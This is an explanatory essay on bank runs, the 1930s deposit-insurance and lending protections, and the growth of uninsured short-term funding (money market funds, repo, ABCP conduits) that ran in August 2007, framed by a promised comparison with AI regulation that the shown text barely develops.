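# Bank-run protections, the shadow-banking run of 2007–2008, and the comparison with AI oversight

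## Bank runs and the protections built in the 1930s

A bank run happens when many of a bank's short-term lenders, usually its depositors, withdraw at once because each fears that the others will get their money out first. Runs helped close thousands of American banks between 1930 and 1933. Congress responded with deposit insurance and rules for banks, and runs by insured depositors were rare for decades afterwards. The next run on that scale, in 2007 and 2008, hit firms and funds that did much the same work as banks but were outside most of those protections. Lawmakers are now writing rules for artificial intelligence that apply to particular developers, models and releases, and the history of banking is evidence on whether a risk can grow outside rules of that kind.

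### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

Banks lend most of their depositors' money to businesses and home buyers who repay over years, but depositors can ask for it back on any working day. Economists use the term maturity transformation for funding long-term or hard-to-sell assets with money that lenders can withdraw at short notice. This is useful because home buyers get decades to repay while depositors keep access to their cash. The bank can serve both because only a few depositors need their cash on an ordinary day.

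Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1 each. It keeps $20 in cash and has lent out $80. The borrowers will repay in full if the bank waits, but a buyer today would pay only 60 cents on the dollar for the loans. If 20 people withdraw, the cash covers them and nobody loses anything. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank has only $68, its $20 in cash plus $48 from selling every loan. The first 68 people in line get their dollar and the last 32 get nothing.

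Depositors have a reason to line up even if they expect only some of the others to withdraw. Once its cash is gone, the bank must sell $1.67 of loans for every $1 it pays out. If 50 people withdraw, the bank sells $50 of loans to raise the $30 it lacks in cash. The 50 people who stayed home then have a claim on the remaining $30 of loans, or 60 cents each. Someone who doesn't need her dollar this year would therefore still do better to withdraw it today if she expects 50 others to do so.

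Before the run, this bank was barely solvent, because its assets were worth exactly the $100 it owed. A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, and illiquid when it cannot pay cash now. The run first made this bank illiquid, and the forced sales then made it insolvent. This is part of why the two are hard to tell apart during a run.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard formal account of bank runs, using a model with three dates. At date 0 everyone deposits one unit in the bank, which invests it. A unit left invested until date 2 grows to R, which is more than 1, while a unit the bank takes out of the investment at date 1 returns only 1. At date 1 each depositor learns privately whether she needs to spend now or can wait until date 2. Nobody can buy ordinary insurance against needing the money early, because no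 insurer could check the claim. The bank gets around this by promising a fixed amount, r1, to anyone who withdraws at date 1 and sharing the rest among those who wait.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example with R equal to 2 and 100 depositors who each put in 1 unit, 25 of whom will need cash early. For the degree of risk aversion the paper assumes, the best promise is 1.28 to each person who withdraws at date 1. Paying 25 people takes 32 units, the other 68 double to 136, and the 75 who waited get 1.813 each. Savers who dislike risk prefer this to investing alone, which would give them 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they did not.

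This bank has two equilibria, situations in which each person's choice is the best available given what everyone else does. If the 75 patient depositors expect only the other 25 to withdraw, waiting pays 1.813 against 1.28, so they wait and the expectation comes true. If they expect everyone to withdraw, waiting pays nothing, because 79 payments of 1.28 already exceed the 100 units the bank can raise, so they withdraw and that expectation also comes true. The bank's loans are the same in both outcomes, which differ only because depositors expect different things. With a fraction f of depositors withdrawing early, each person who waits receives R(1 − f·r1)/(1 − f), which in Diamond's example drops below 1.28 once f passes 56.25 percent.

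A depositor may therefore run on a bank without believing anything bad about it. In Diamond's example, a newspaper reports that a bank is doing poorly, and readers who know the story is wrong may still withdraw because they expect other readers to. He adds that a bank does well to have a large lobby, since a queue reaching the street could start a run by itself. A bank could make itself safe from runs by promising less, with r1 set at 1, but its depositors would then be no better off than if they had held the investments themselves.

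Not every run is a pure panic of this sort. Diamond and Dybvig contrast their view with an older one, from the economist Irving Fisher, in which depositors withdraw because the bank's assets have lost value and they want to limit their own losses. The difference matters for policy because a credible promise can stop a panic at little cost, but someone has to bear a real loss. In practice the two mix, because real losses at some banks give depositors reason to doubt the rest, and there were many such losses during the Depression.

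### The failures of 1930 to 1933

An average of more than 600 American banks failed each year during the 1920s. Most were small and rural. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) history of deposit insurance, the prevailing view was that their failure strengthened the banking system. That view changed in the last months of 1930, when a wave of failures led large numbers of depositors to try to withdraw their money in cash. Banks cut credit and sold assets to meet the demand, which lowered asset prices and left other banks even shorter of cash. The banks that failed that year included the Bank of United States in New York City, one of the largest in the country.

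| Year | Banks suspended | Deposits in those banks | Losses borne by depositors | Losses as a share of all commercial bank deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 659 | $231 million | $77 million | 0.18% |
| 1930 | 1,350 | $837 million | $237 million | 0.57% |
| 1931 | 2,293 | $1,690 million | $390 million | 1.01% |
| 1932 | 1,453 | $706 million | $168 million | 0.57% |
| 1933 | 4,000 | $3,597 million | $540 million | 2.15% |

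These figures, also from the FDIC's history, count every bank that closed because of financial difficulties, including some that later reopened. From 1930 through 1933, about 9,100 banks closed and their depositors lost $1.3 billion, roughly a fifth of their deposits. The closures also hurt the wider economy, because a bank that calls in its loans stops the projects those loans were paying for. Diamond and Dybvig argue that this was the main harm, whereas Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had stressed the shrinking money supply. In his Nobel lecture, Dybvig (2022) credits Ben Bernanke with documenting that bank failures did considerable economic damage in the Depression.

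The Federal Reserve did little to help. Its officials mostly blamed the failures on bad management, and they felt no responsibility for most of the banks that failed in 1930 because those banks did not belong to the Federal Reserve System. In January 1932 the government set up a separate lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which had authorized almost $900 million in loans to more than 4,000 banks by the end of that year. But Congress ordered it to publish the borrowers' names. Depositors saw the listed banks as weak and often rushed to withdraw their money, so many banks that needed loans stopped applying for them.

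By March 4, 1933, the day of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration, every state had declared a bank holiday, meaning an official closure of its banks. Roosevelt declared a national bank holiday starting March 6. About 4,000 banks never reopened.

### Which step of the run each protection blocks

A bank run begins when something alarms depositors and even those who don't yet need their money withdraw it. The bank sells loans at a loss to pay them. That loss falls on the depositors who remain, which gives more of them a reason to withdraw. The measures of the 1930s interrupt this process at different points.

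Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay deposits, up to a limit, if a bank fails. With it, the depositor in the example above who could have waited gets her dollar whether 20 people withdraw or 100, so she has no reason to join the line. Diamond and Dybvig show that insurance removes the bad equilibrium. In the simplest version of their model, it costs the government nothing because no run ever starts. A government can make the promise believable because it can tax, while a private insurer would need reserves large enough to cover a general panic.

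Banks already had a cruder way to stop a run: they could suspend withdrawals once too many people turned up. But unless a bank knows how many depositors really need cash, it will turn away some who do. The FDIC's history offers some evidence that restricting withdrawals helps prevent runs. Mutual savings banks, which could legally do so, had not suffered seriously from runs, and only 36 percent of them had joined the insurance fund when it opened, compared with 90 percent of commercial banks.

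Deposit insurance had powerful opponents in 1933. Roosevelt had said it would never work, and the president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". Critics warned that it would remove the penalty for bad management, and they could point to state insurance schemes, which had all collapsed by early 1930. Congress still included it in the Banking Act of 1933 because public demand was strong. The new FDIC began insuring deposits on January 1, 1934, up to $2,500 per depositor, and the limit rose to $5,000 that July. The Banking Act of 1935 then replaced the temporary fund with a permanent one.

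Central bank lending works one step later, by preventing the forced sale. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends against good collateral when private lenders withdraw, so a bank can borrow against its loans instead of selling them. If the central bank lent the full $80 in the example, the bank could pay all 100 depositors and wait for its borrowers to repay.

The Federal Reserve had offered something like this since its founding through the discount window, the facility at which it lends to banks, but it limited both the collateral it accepted and the banks that could borrow. Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, traces the limits on collateral to a doctrine that a central bank should deal mainly in "real bills", short-term debts that finance goods on their way to market and are repaid when the goods sell. A bank whose money was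 in mortgages had few such debts to offer. Only member banks could borrow, and Carter Glass, the original act's leading author in Congress, reminded the Senate in 1922 that the Reserve Banks were "banks of banks". In February 1932 Congress loosened the collateral rules, at first temporarily, and let smaller member banks that had run out of eligible collateral borrow against other assets that satisfied their Reserve Bank.

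Unlike insurance, lending of this kind depends on someone deciding to provide it in the middle of a crisis. Diamond and Dybvig point out that depositors may run simply because they doubt the central bank's willingness to lend, and in the early 1930s they would have been right to doubt it. But an unconditional promise to rescue banks short of cash would give every bank an incentive to take the same risks as the others, expecting a joint rescue.

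Supervision and capital rules work earlier, by keeping banks out of the kind of trouble that alarms depositors. Insurance made them more necessary, because an insured depositor has no reason to care how the bank lends. The FDIC's hastily assembled examiners had to inspect almost 8,000 state banks in about three months before the fund opened, and they rejected 12 percent of the applicants. The agency then pressed banks to hold capital, the owners' money, equal to at least 10 percent of deposits after writing off bad assets. Among insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, the share without enough capital fell from 35 percent at first to 13 percent by the end of 1934. The 1933 Act also raised the minimum capital for nationally chartered banks, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises them. The 1935 Act let the FDIC end a bank's insurance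 if the bank persisted in unsafe practices.

Capital makes a run harder to start but does not remove the second equilibrium. If the bank in the example also had $10 of its owners' money and lent it out, it would have $20 in cash and $90 in loans against the same $100 of deposits. Then 35 people could withdraw before anyone who waited lost money. A full run would still ruin the bank and leave the last 26 people with nothing.

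The 1933 Act barred member banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and let the Federal Reserve Board cap the rates on other deposits. The 1935 Act extended similar limits to insured banks outside the Federal Reserve System. Maues explains in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* that Congress thought banks competing for deposits with higher rates had to lend more recklessly to cover the interest. The rate ceilings were the measure least directly connected to runs, since they worked years in advance and only through the quality of loans. They also gave savers a reason to move their money out of banks as soon as something else paid more.

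Finally, the 1933 Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and trade securities. Institutions had a year to choose between the two. A commercial bank could draw no more than 10 percent of its income from securities, though underwriting government bonds was exempt. The separation was meant to keep stock market losses away from deposits and the payments system, and so remove another possible cause of alarm. Maues notes that it caused little controversy in 1933 but a good deal later, and that Congress repealed the ban on affiliations between commercial and investment banks in 1999.

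### How rare runs became

Bank failures fell abruptly. By the FDIC's count, more than 9,000 banks failed in the four years before 1934, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. The agency handled 370 failures from 1934 through 1941, mostly of small banks, and 28 from 1942 through 1945. There were no more than five in any year of the late 1940s and the 1950s, and none in 1962. At the opening of the FDIC's headquarters in 1963, Wright Patman, the chairman of the House banking committee, said he thought there should be more failures.

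Bank failures are only a rough guide to runs, since a bank can fail without one. The FDIC history reports that runs were no longer a significant problem by the end of 1934, although local worries about a particular bank still occasionally set one off. Some began because bank examiners had stayed longer than people were used to.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to deposit insurance. In 1934 the FDIC itself also credited government loans, the earlier failure of weak banks, and the recovering economy. During the war, banks then built up cash and government securities, which made up 79 percent of their assets by the end of 1944, so they had little they might have to sell at a loss. *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2009) is less cautious and credits deposit insurance and discount-window lending with ending runs on traditional banks in 1934. The later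 record broadly supports this view. By the early 1960s loans were back to half of bank assets and bankers were taking more risk, but the old panics had not returned, though this was partly due to a strong economy.

People got used to the absence of bank runs. In a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog, from Washington University's business school, Dybvig recalled that when he and Diamond first presented their paper at Wharton, someone in the audience objected that there weren't any bank runs any more and asked why they were interested in economic history. But their published article cites two aborted runs from 1982, on a savings institution in Connecticut and a bank in Texas, as well as the large uninsured deposits at the failed Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma City.

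### Where the protections stopped

The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the firms and activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. In the 1930s Congress drew it around chartered, deposit-taking banks. Banks that applied and passed an examination received deposit insurance, members of the Federal Reserve System had regular access to the discount window, and the capital standards and rate ceilings applied to the same institutions. This boundary was reasonable because the runs had been on deposits. But it made protection depend on a firm's legal form, so a securities firm funded with overnight loans had neither insurance nor a regular lender of last resort.

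The limit on insurance also left many deposits unprotected. According to the FDIC, $18.1 billion of the $40.1 billion deposited in insured banks in 1934 was insured, so more than half the money was above the limit or otherwise uncovered. Congress raised the limit many times. It reached $100,000 in 1980, according to Bradley's *A Historical Perspective on Deposit Insurance Coverage*, and is now $250,000. But either limit covers little of the money of a company with millions to deposit, and such a company can still lose by waiting to withdraw, as the run on large uninsured deposits in 2023 showed again. Gorton and Metrick observe that under the $100,000 cap, mutual funds and cash-rich companies had no easy access to safe short-term investments, so they looked for a substitute. Dybvig, in the same interview, argued for insuring deposits completely.

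Congress did leave nonbanks one way to borrow from the Federal Reserve. In July 1932 the Emergency Relief and Construction Act added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act, which let the Reserve Banks lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in unusual and exigent circumstances. At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to agree, and the borrower had to post acceptable collateral and show that it could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* counts 123 such loans over four years, worth $1.5 million, the largest of them $300,000. The Fed then did not use the power for about seventy years. Sastry concludes from the legislative record that its framers meant it for ordinary businesses and individuals whom frightened banks were turning away. Nothing in that history suggests that Congress meant it as a standing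 backstop for financial firms outside the banking system, and a firm that had no other backstop could not know in advance whether the Fed would lend to it.

Diamond and Dybvig recognized in 1983 that their argument applied beyond banks. Any firm that pays for illiquid assets with very short-term debt can face the same two outcomes. A lender who expects others not to renew their loans may do best to refuse as well, even if the firm would be solvent if everyone renewed. Diamond and Dybvig were partly reassured because companies that issued short-term debt at the time usually arranged a backup line of credit with a bank. They thought this meant that most of the economy's liquidity risk still passed through insured banks, provided the lines of credit were binding commitments.

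## How short-term funding grew outside insured banks

Short-term funding began to leave insured banks before Diamond and Dybvig published their 1983 paper. Small savers moved their money first, in the 1970s, because rate ceilings dating from 1933 kept banks from paying them a market return. Companies and large investors held sums far above the insurance limit, and many of them lent the money against collateral instead of depositing it. By early 2007, the firms and vehicles that took this money were together comparable in size to the banking system.

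### Rate ceilings and money market funds

For about thirty years the ceilings made little difference because market rates were below them. In 1936 a bank could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings deposits, while Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, paid less than a quarter of one percent. By 1966 bills paid nearly 5 percent. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), the Federal Reserve tried to keep up with market rates by raising the ceilings for commercial banks in late 1965. Large banks used the higher rates to draw money away from savings banks and savings and loan associations, which left mortgage borrowers short of credit. Congress responded in September 1966 by putting ceilings on those lenders too, slightly above the ones for commercial banks.

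Market rates kept rising. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), most Americans earned less than 5 percent on their savings while paying 10 percent or more to borrow. A Treasury bill cost at least $10,000, which most savers didn't have. Banks that couldn't offer savers more interest gave away toasters and umbrellas instead.

Money market funds gave savers a way around the ceilings. These funds pool savers' money to buy short-term debt, such as Treasury bills, large bank certificates of deposit and commercial paper, which companies issue. Investors can redeem their shares at any time and expect a dollar for each. The first fund opened in 1972, and Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) counts 36 in 1975 and 90 in 1980. From 1974, some funds let investors write checks. To savers, a fund looked much like a bank account with a better rate, but it was uninsured.

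Banks complained that the funds were taking deposits without a banking license, which the 1933 Act prohibited. In 1979 the Justice Department disagreed, reasoning that the funds' investors were shareholders who bore any change in the value of the investments. It called check-writing a "formality". This described the contract correctly, but the funds worked to keep the share price at one dollar, so investors rarely saw any change in value.

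Officials also considered applying bank-like rules to the funds. One proposal was to extend the rate ceilings to them, but the Federal Reserve preferred to phase the ceilings out. In 1981 its chairman, Paul Volcker, asked Congress to make the funds hold reserves, as banks had to. He was concerned with controlling the money supply and keeping competition with banks fair, and much less with runs. Congress declined after the funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that the funds were different enough from banks to be exempt.

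Congress loosened the rules on banks instead. A 1980 law phased out the interest-rate ceilings on savings deposits by 1986, and a 1982 law let banks immediately offer a new type of account at market rates. But the ban on paying interest on demand deposits stayed until 2011. After 1980, households could get around it with interest-paying accounts that allowed check-like payments, so in practice the ban applied only to businesses.

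### Company cash and collateral

Before the crisis, deposit insurance covered up to $100,000 per bank, so a company with $50 million set aside for wages and taxes would have needed accounts at 500 banks to insure all of it. If it kept the money in one checking account, it would have earned no interest and been an unsecured creditor of the bank for all but $100,000.

Repo gave the company an alternative. A repo is a short-term loan arranged as the sale of a security with an agreement to buy it back. The company pays a securities dealer $50 million today for bonds worth $52 million, and the dealer agrees to buy them back tomorrow for $50 million plus about $7,000, which is a day's interest at 5 percent a year. If the dealer doesn't, the company keeps the bonds and can sell them. The extra $2 million of bonds is the haircut, the part of the collateral's value that the lender won't lend against.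 It protects the company if the bonds have lost value by the time it sells them.

Gorton and Metrick describe collateral as the counterpart of deposit insurance in this kind of banking, but it protects lenders less completely. The FDIC pays an insured depositor even if the bank's loans have lost value. A repo lender whose borrower fails recovers only what a buyer will pay for the collateral, and only if bankruptcy law allows the lender to sell it.

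### The bankruptcy exemption for repo

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the automatic stay stops its creditors from seizing or selling its property while the court sorts out their claims. This gives the company a chance to reorganize, but even a short delay defeats the purpose of lending overnight. The problem became obvious in 1982, when Lombard-Wall, a government securities dealer, went bankrupt. A Senate report later said that the proceedings and the press coverage had hurt financial markets.

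In 1984 Congress exempted repo from the bankruptcy stay. Morrison, Roe and Sontchi (2014), in *Rolling Back the Repo Safe Harbors*, explain that the exemption at first covered a short list of easily sold collateral, mainly Treasury securities, federal agency securities and bank certificates of deposit. In 2005 Congress added mortgages and mortgage-related securities. A repo lender holding a bond backed by home loans could now sell it as soon as the borrower failed, while other creditors waited for the court.

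The argument for the exemption is that it stops one failure from causing others, because repo lenders who can sell their collateral immediately can cover their losses and pay their own debts. Morrison and colleagues accept that the exemption makes repo easier to sell and cheaper for borrowers, but argue that it makes a crisis worse because it gives lenders less reason to lend for longer periods, and many may sell the same kind of collateral at once in a panic. Morrison and colleagues would limit the exemption to Treasury securities and similar assets. *Bankruptcy Exemption of Repo Markets*, by Acharya, Anshuman and Viswanathan, formally models the same trade-off. In the model, the exemption lets financial firms borrow more in normal times, but their creditors sell off collateral when its underlying quality deteriorates.

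Company treasurers valued the exemption because they wanted a small return on cash they might need the next day. Repo with this protection worked much like a demand deposit, but without the government guarantee.

### From a company's cash to a household's mortgage

Securitization supplied much of the bond collateral. In a securitization, a dealer pools thousands of loans and transfers them to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling bonds. Some of the bonds have first claim on the borrowers' payments and others absorb the first losses, so a pool of risky mortgages can produce bonds with the highest credit rating. From 2001 through 2006, lenders made about $2.5 trillion of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records or little documentation. Gorton and Metrick report that securitization financed about 80 percent of the subprime mortgages made in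 2005 and 2006.

The shortest route from a company's cash to a household had four steps:

1. The company bought shares in a money market fund, which it could redeem on any working day.
2. The fund lent the cash overnight to a securities dealer and took securities or loans as collateral.
3. The dealer lent the cash to a mortgage company and took the company's new mortgages as collateral, which the dealer could pledge again for its own borrowing.
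4. The mortgage company lent to the household, often for thirty years.

Lewis (2023), in *Creditor Rights, Collateral Reuse, and Credit Supply*, finds that credit lines from dealers funded an average of 61 percent of assets in a sample of twelve large mortgage companies that took no deposits. These credit lines were legally repos.

Many mortgages took a longer route, which *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) divides into seven steps. The table lists them starting from the cash. A conduit is a vehicle set up to hold loans or securities and fund them with asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), which is short-term debt backed by those assets.

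| Step | Who did it | Where the money came from | At an insured bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in the cash | Money market funds and similar funds | Shares redeemable at one dollar | The bank takes a deposit |
| Hold the finished bonds | Conduits, structured investment vehicles, hedge funds | Repo, ABCP, longer-term notes | No such step |
| Repackage bonds into new bonds | Securities dealers | Sale of the new bonds | No such step |
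| Hold bonds awaiting repackaging | Dealers and conduits | Repo, ABCP | No such step |
| Turn pools of loans into bonds | Securities dealers | Sale of the bonds | No such step |
| Hold loans until there are enough for a pool | Conduits | ABCP | No such step |
| Lend to the household | Finance companies | Commercial paper, longer-term notes, bonds | The bank makes the loan and keeps it |

A single insured bank would have performed all the steps in this table, taking the deposit and making the loan, with deposit insurance and the discount window behind it. In the longer chain, the fund's shareholders, the buyers of ABCP and the repo lenders could each withdraw separately, and none of them had deposit insurance, so a run could start at several points.

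Not every chain had all seven steps. A pool of good car loans might go from the lender to a conduit and stop there. The steps also depended on each other, because dealers used the bonds from securitization as collateral to borrow for the next round of loans.

Insured banks sponsored many of the vehicles and promised to lend to them if other lenders withdrew, partly because capital rules required less of the owners' money against such promises than against loans on a bank's own books. According to Pozsar and colleagues, investors thought the system was safe because banks and other private firms had promised it cash or credit protection. But the firms that sold this protection underestimated how far the prices of highly rated securities would fall together in a crisis, so they charged too little for it and set aside too little to honor it. Even a binding credit line, the safeguard Diamond and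 Dybvig had counted on, works only if the bank that promised it can still lend.

### How large it was by 2007

Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the size of these markets with the banking system in a June 2008 speech, *Reducing Systemic Risk in a Dynamic Financial System* (Geithner 2008). He said that ABCP conduits, structured investment vehicles and several similar arrangements had assets of about $2.2 trillion in early 2007. Overnight tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank settles the trades and holds the collateral, financed another $2.5 trillion of assets. Hedge funds held about $1.8 trillion, and the five big investment banks had combined balance sheets of $4 trillion. The whole banking system had assets of about $10 trillion.

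The four figures add up to $10.5 trillion, but that total counts some assets twice. If an investment bank held $10 billion of mortgage bonds and borrowed against them overnight in tri-party repo, the $10 billion would appear in both the investment banks' total and the tri-party total. Geithner said that repo financed "some of these very assets". The figures also measure different things. Hedge funds' assets, for instance, include those bought with investors' own money rather than with short-term debt. Even so, the comparison shows that this kind of funding had become too large to treat as a fringe of the banking system.

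Pozsar and colleagues give a much larger number, nearly $22 trillion of liabilities in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for banks. This figure is a poor guide to how much money investors could withdraw in a run. Pozsar and colleagues warn that it counts some money more than once, since it includes both a money market fund's shares and the commercial paper the fund buys with the proceeds. It also includes the debt of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and a large amount of long-term bonds whose holders can sell them but cannot demand early repayment.

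The system had no common name until after the run started. In August 2007 Paul McCulley of the asset manager PIMCO called it the "shadow banking system" at the Federal Reserve's annual meeting in Jackson Hole, as he recalls in PIMCO's *The Shadow Banking System and Hyman Minsky's Economic Journey*. He meant institutions that funded themselves with uninsured short-term money, with or without a backup credit line from a real bank. Economists now use the term for maturity transformation by firms or vehicles without deposit insurance or regular central bank credit.

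Pozsar and colleagues adopted the term "shadow banking" although they found it somewhat pejorative. Melanie Fein, a former Federal Reserve lawyer whose later clients included mutual funds, objects to using it for money market funds because the SEC regulates them closely. She is right that the funds were always regulated, but they promised cash on demand while holding debt that matured later, and neither deposit insurance nor regular central bank lending backed that promise.

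### Whether the protections pushed the activity out

Rules drove some short-term funding out of banks, but it also grew outside them for reasons that had little to do with the rules of the 1930s.

The evidence that ceilings on deposit interest rates pushed money out of banks is strongest for savers in the 1970s. Money market funds appeared once market rates had passed the ceilings, and they offered savers the returns that banks were not allowed to pay. The ceilings also hurt banks' ability to lend. In *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, Koch (2015) used records of individual banks going back to 1959 and found that their credit growth contracted sharply when the ceilings were binding.

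But the growth in the number of funds, from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, suggests that the ceilings were not the only reason for them, since banks could by then match their rates. This counts funds, not dollars, so it shows only that the business stayed attractive. Companies may have been pushed toward the funds for longer, because the ban on interest on their checking accounts was still in force in 2007.

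Companies with large balances turned to repo because they wanted protection for their money, and deposit insurance covered only the first $100,000. Lighter rules for banks would therefore have done little to bring them back, but a much higher insurance limit might have.

Geithner said that financial innovation had made it easier for money "to flow around the constraints of regulation", but he also listed other causes: a worldwide surplus of savings, a long period of low interest rates and freer movement of capital between countries. These encouraged more borrowing throughout the financial system. Congress had put securities firms outside the insured system in 1933, so the five investment banks, with their $4 trillion, grew there and had not moved out of insured banking.

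The law also gave repo a bankruptcy exemption that it denied to most other lending. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, call this exemption crucial to the growth of shadow banking. The timing is at least consistent with their view. Morrison and colleagues show that overnight repo by the largest dealers grew sharply after 2005 while longer repo stayed roughly level, and that collateral they class as less liquid made up nearly 60 percent of those dealers' repos by 2008. They call this suggestive but do not claim it proves a cause.

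Lewis has stronger evidence. The 2005 law changed the treatment of risky mortgage collateral but not of mortgage bonds from federal agencies, which already had the exemption, so dealers with more of the risky collateral stood to gain more. Lewis compared dealers that lent to the same mortgage company, which rules out the company's own need for money as the explanation. After the change, the dealers with more to gain increased their funding to the companies by 29.6 percent relative to the others. Lewis acknowledges that some of this could be business moving between dealers, but she also estimates that total funding to the companies rose by 19.9 percent. Dealers also became willing to lend against riskier loans, including mortgages whose borrowers were 120 to 180 days behind on payments.

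Even so, the 2005 change can explain only the last part of the boom. Slightly more than half of the subprime loans made from 2001 to 2006 came before 2005. The exemption probably sped up a market that was already growing quickly.

What a regulator should do depends partly on why short-term funding grew outside insured banks. In his 2008 speech, Geithner wanted stricter requirements for firms with access to central bank lending, but not so strict that they ended up "pushing more capital to the unregulated part of the financial system". That worry is sensible if regulation causes the shift. But money market funds, which first attracted savers because of ceilings on deposit interest rates, remained after Congress removed those ceilings, which it had done before Geithner spoke.

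## Asset-backed commercial paper and the first run, August 2007

The first run on shadow banking was on asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), which came mostly from conduits that supervised banks had set up. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010), in *When Safe Proved Risky*, put the amount outstanding in August 2007 at $1.18 trillion. Commercial banks sponsored about three-quarters of the market at the start of that year.

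### How a conduit worked

Suppose a bank wants to finance $100 million of loans that borrowers will repay over four years. It sets up a conduit, a shell company that the bank manages but keeps off its own balance sheet. The conduit sells 30-day paper, mostly to money market funds, and buys the loans with the proceeds. When the paper matures, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old, and it has to keep doing this until the borrowers have paid. A bank performs the same maturity transformation with deposits.

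The conduits of the 1980s took less of this risk. According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl, they held mainly short- and medium-term assets, such as unpaid bills owed to the sponsor's clients by their customers, and some began buying long-term assets only in the late 1990s. Regulations kept money market funds from buying long-term mortgage bonds directly, but they could buy commercial paper from a conduit that held those bonds.

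A fund would do so only if it expected repayment even when nobody wanted the conduit's next issue, so the sponsoring bank promised to step in. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez distinguish several versions of this promise in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013). Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to repay only if the assets were not in default. Investors could usually still avoid losses on bad loans, because the contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set level, and both normally came with plenty of warning. Half the outstanding paper was due within 28 days, so an investor who heard bad news could decline to renew and collect in full before the assets were officially in default.

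Some sponsors promised investors less protection. Extendible paper let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before investors were repaid. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also sold longer-term debt that had no guarantee, and they planned to raise cash by selling assets if investors stopped buying their paper. In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of ABCP, extendible notes 19 percent, credit guarantees 13 percent and SIV arrangements 7 percent.

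### What the bank had to hold

American regulators required banks to hold capital against the risk that a borrower would default, but not against the risk of a temporary cash shortage. Until 2004 they treated a short-term liquidity guarantee as carrying only the risk of a cash shortage. The table shows the result for $100 million of ordinary loans, which required capital of about 8 percent.

| How the bank finances the loans | Amount that counts | Capital required |
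|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $100 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $100 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| The same conduit under the 2004 rule | $10 million | $0.8 million |

Most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5 to 10 percent of their assets, which needed full capital, so the saving was slightly smaller.

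Conduits probably made money only because of this saving. Acharya and colleagues estimate that a sponsor earned about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets a year, or $100,000 on $100 million. They assume that capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt. Holding the full $8 million would then have cost an extra $400,000 a year, while holding $0.8 million cost only $40,000. The earnings estimate relies on figures published by just two banks, but actual earnings would have to be more than four times as high to change the conclusion.

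Acharya and colleagues call this regulatory arbitrage, or restructuring an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its risk stays the same. Regulators had an opportunity to stop it after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles. In 2003 the American accounting standards board told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators made permanent a temporary rule that excluded those assets from risk-based capital calculations, and decided that short-term liquidity guarantees would count at 10 percent (Federal Reserve Board, 2004). According to American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*, the FDIC had first proposed 20 percent and the industry wanted 7.

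A separate test compared a bank's capital with its total assets, including any conduits on its balance sheet. Most large American banks got around this test by selling outsiders a small note that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which let them take the conduit off the balance sheet again. By one industry estimate, these notes came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets. After Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper, it had less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

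The amount of ABCP had been flat since late 2001 and began growing again in late 2004. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The timing alone is weak evidence of arbitrage, because the mortgage boom was also under way. But Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Acharya and colleagues also found that large banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but found no such relationship for credit guarantees. This is their most persuasive finding, because a bank that merely wanted more of these assets could have used either guarantee.

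Banks supplied the paper because it let them hold less capital, but Kacperczyk and Schnabl note that some observers attribute much of the market's growth to demand from money market funds.

By January 2007 Citigroup sponsored $92.7 billion of ABCP, slightly more than its regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored $68.6 billion, more than twice its capital.

### August 2007

Investors in ABCP can run on a conduit just by not buying new paper when the old paper matures, without lining up to withdraw their money. The conduit must then find the money to repay them elsewhere.

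On July 31, two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested in subprime mortgages filed for bankruptcy. American Home Mortgage, a lender that took no deposits, filed on August 6. McCabe (2010), in *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises*, treats that filing as the real start of the ABCP crisis. American Home's conduit, Broadhollow, used its right to delay repayment, so investors had to wait for their money while earning less than the market rate. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the American mortgage securities they held.

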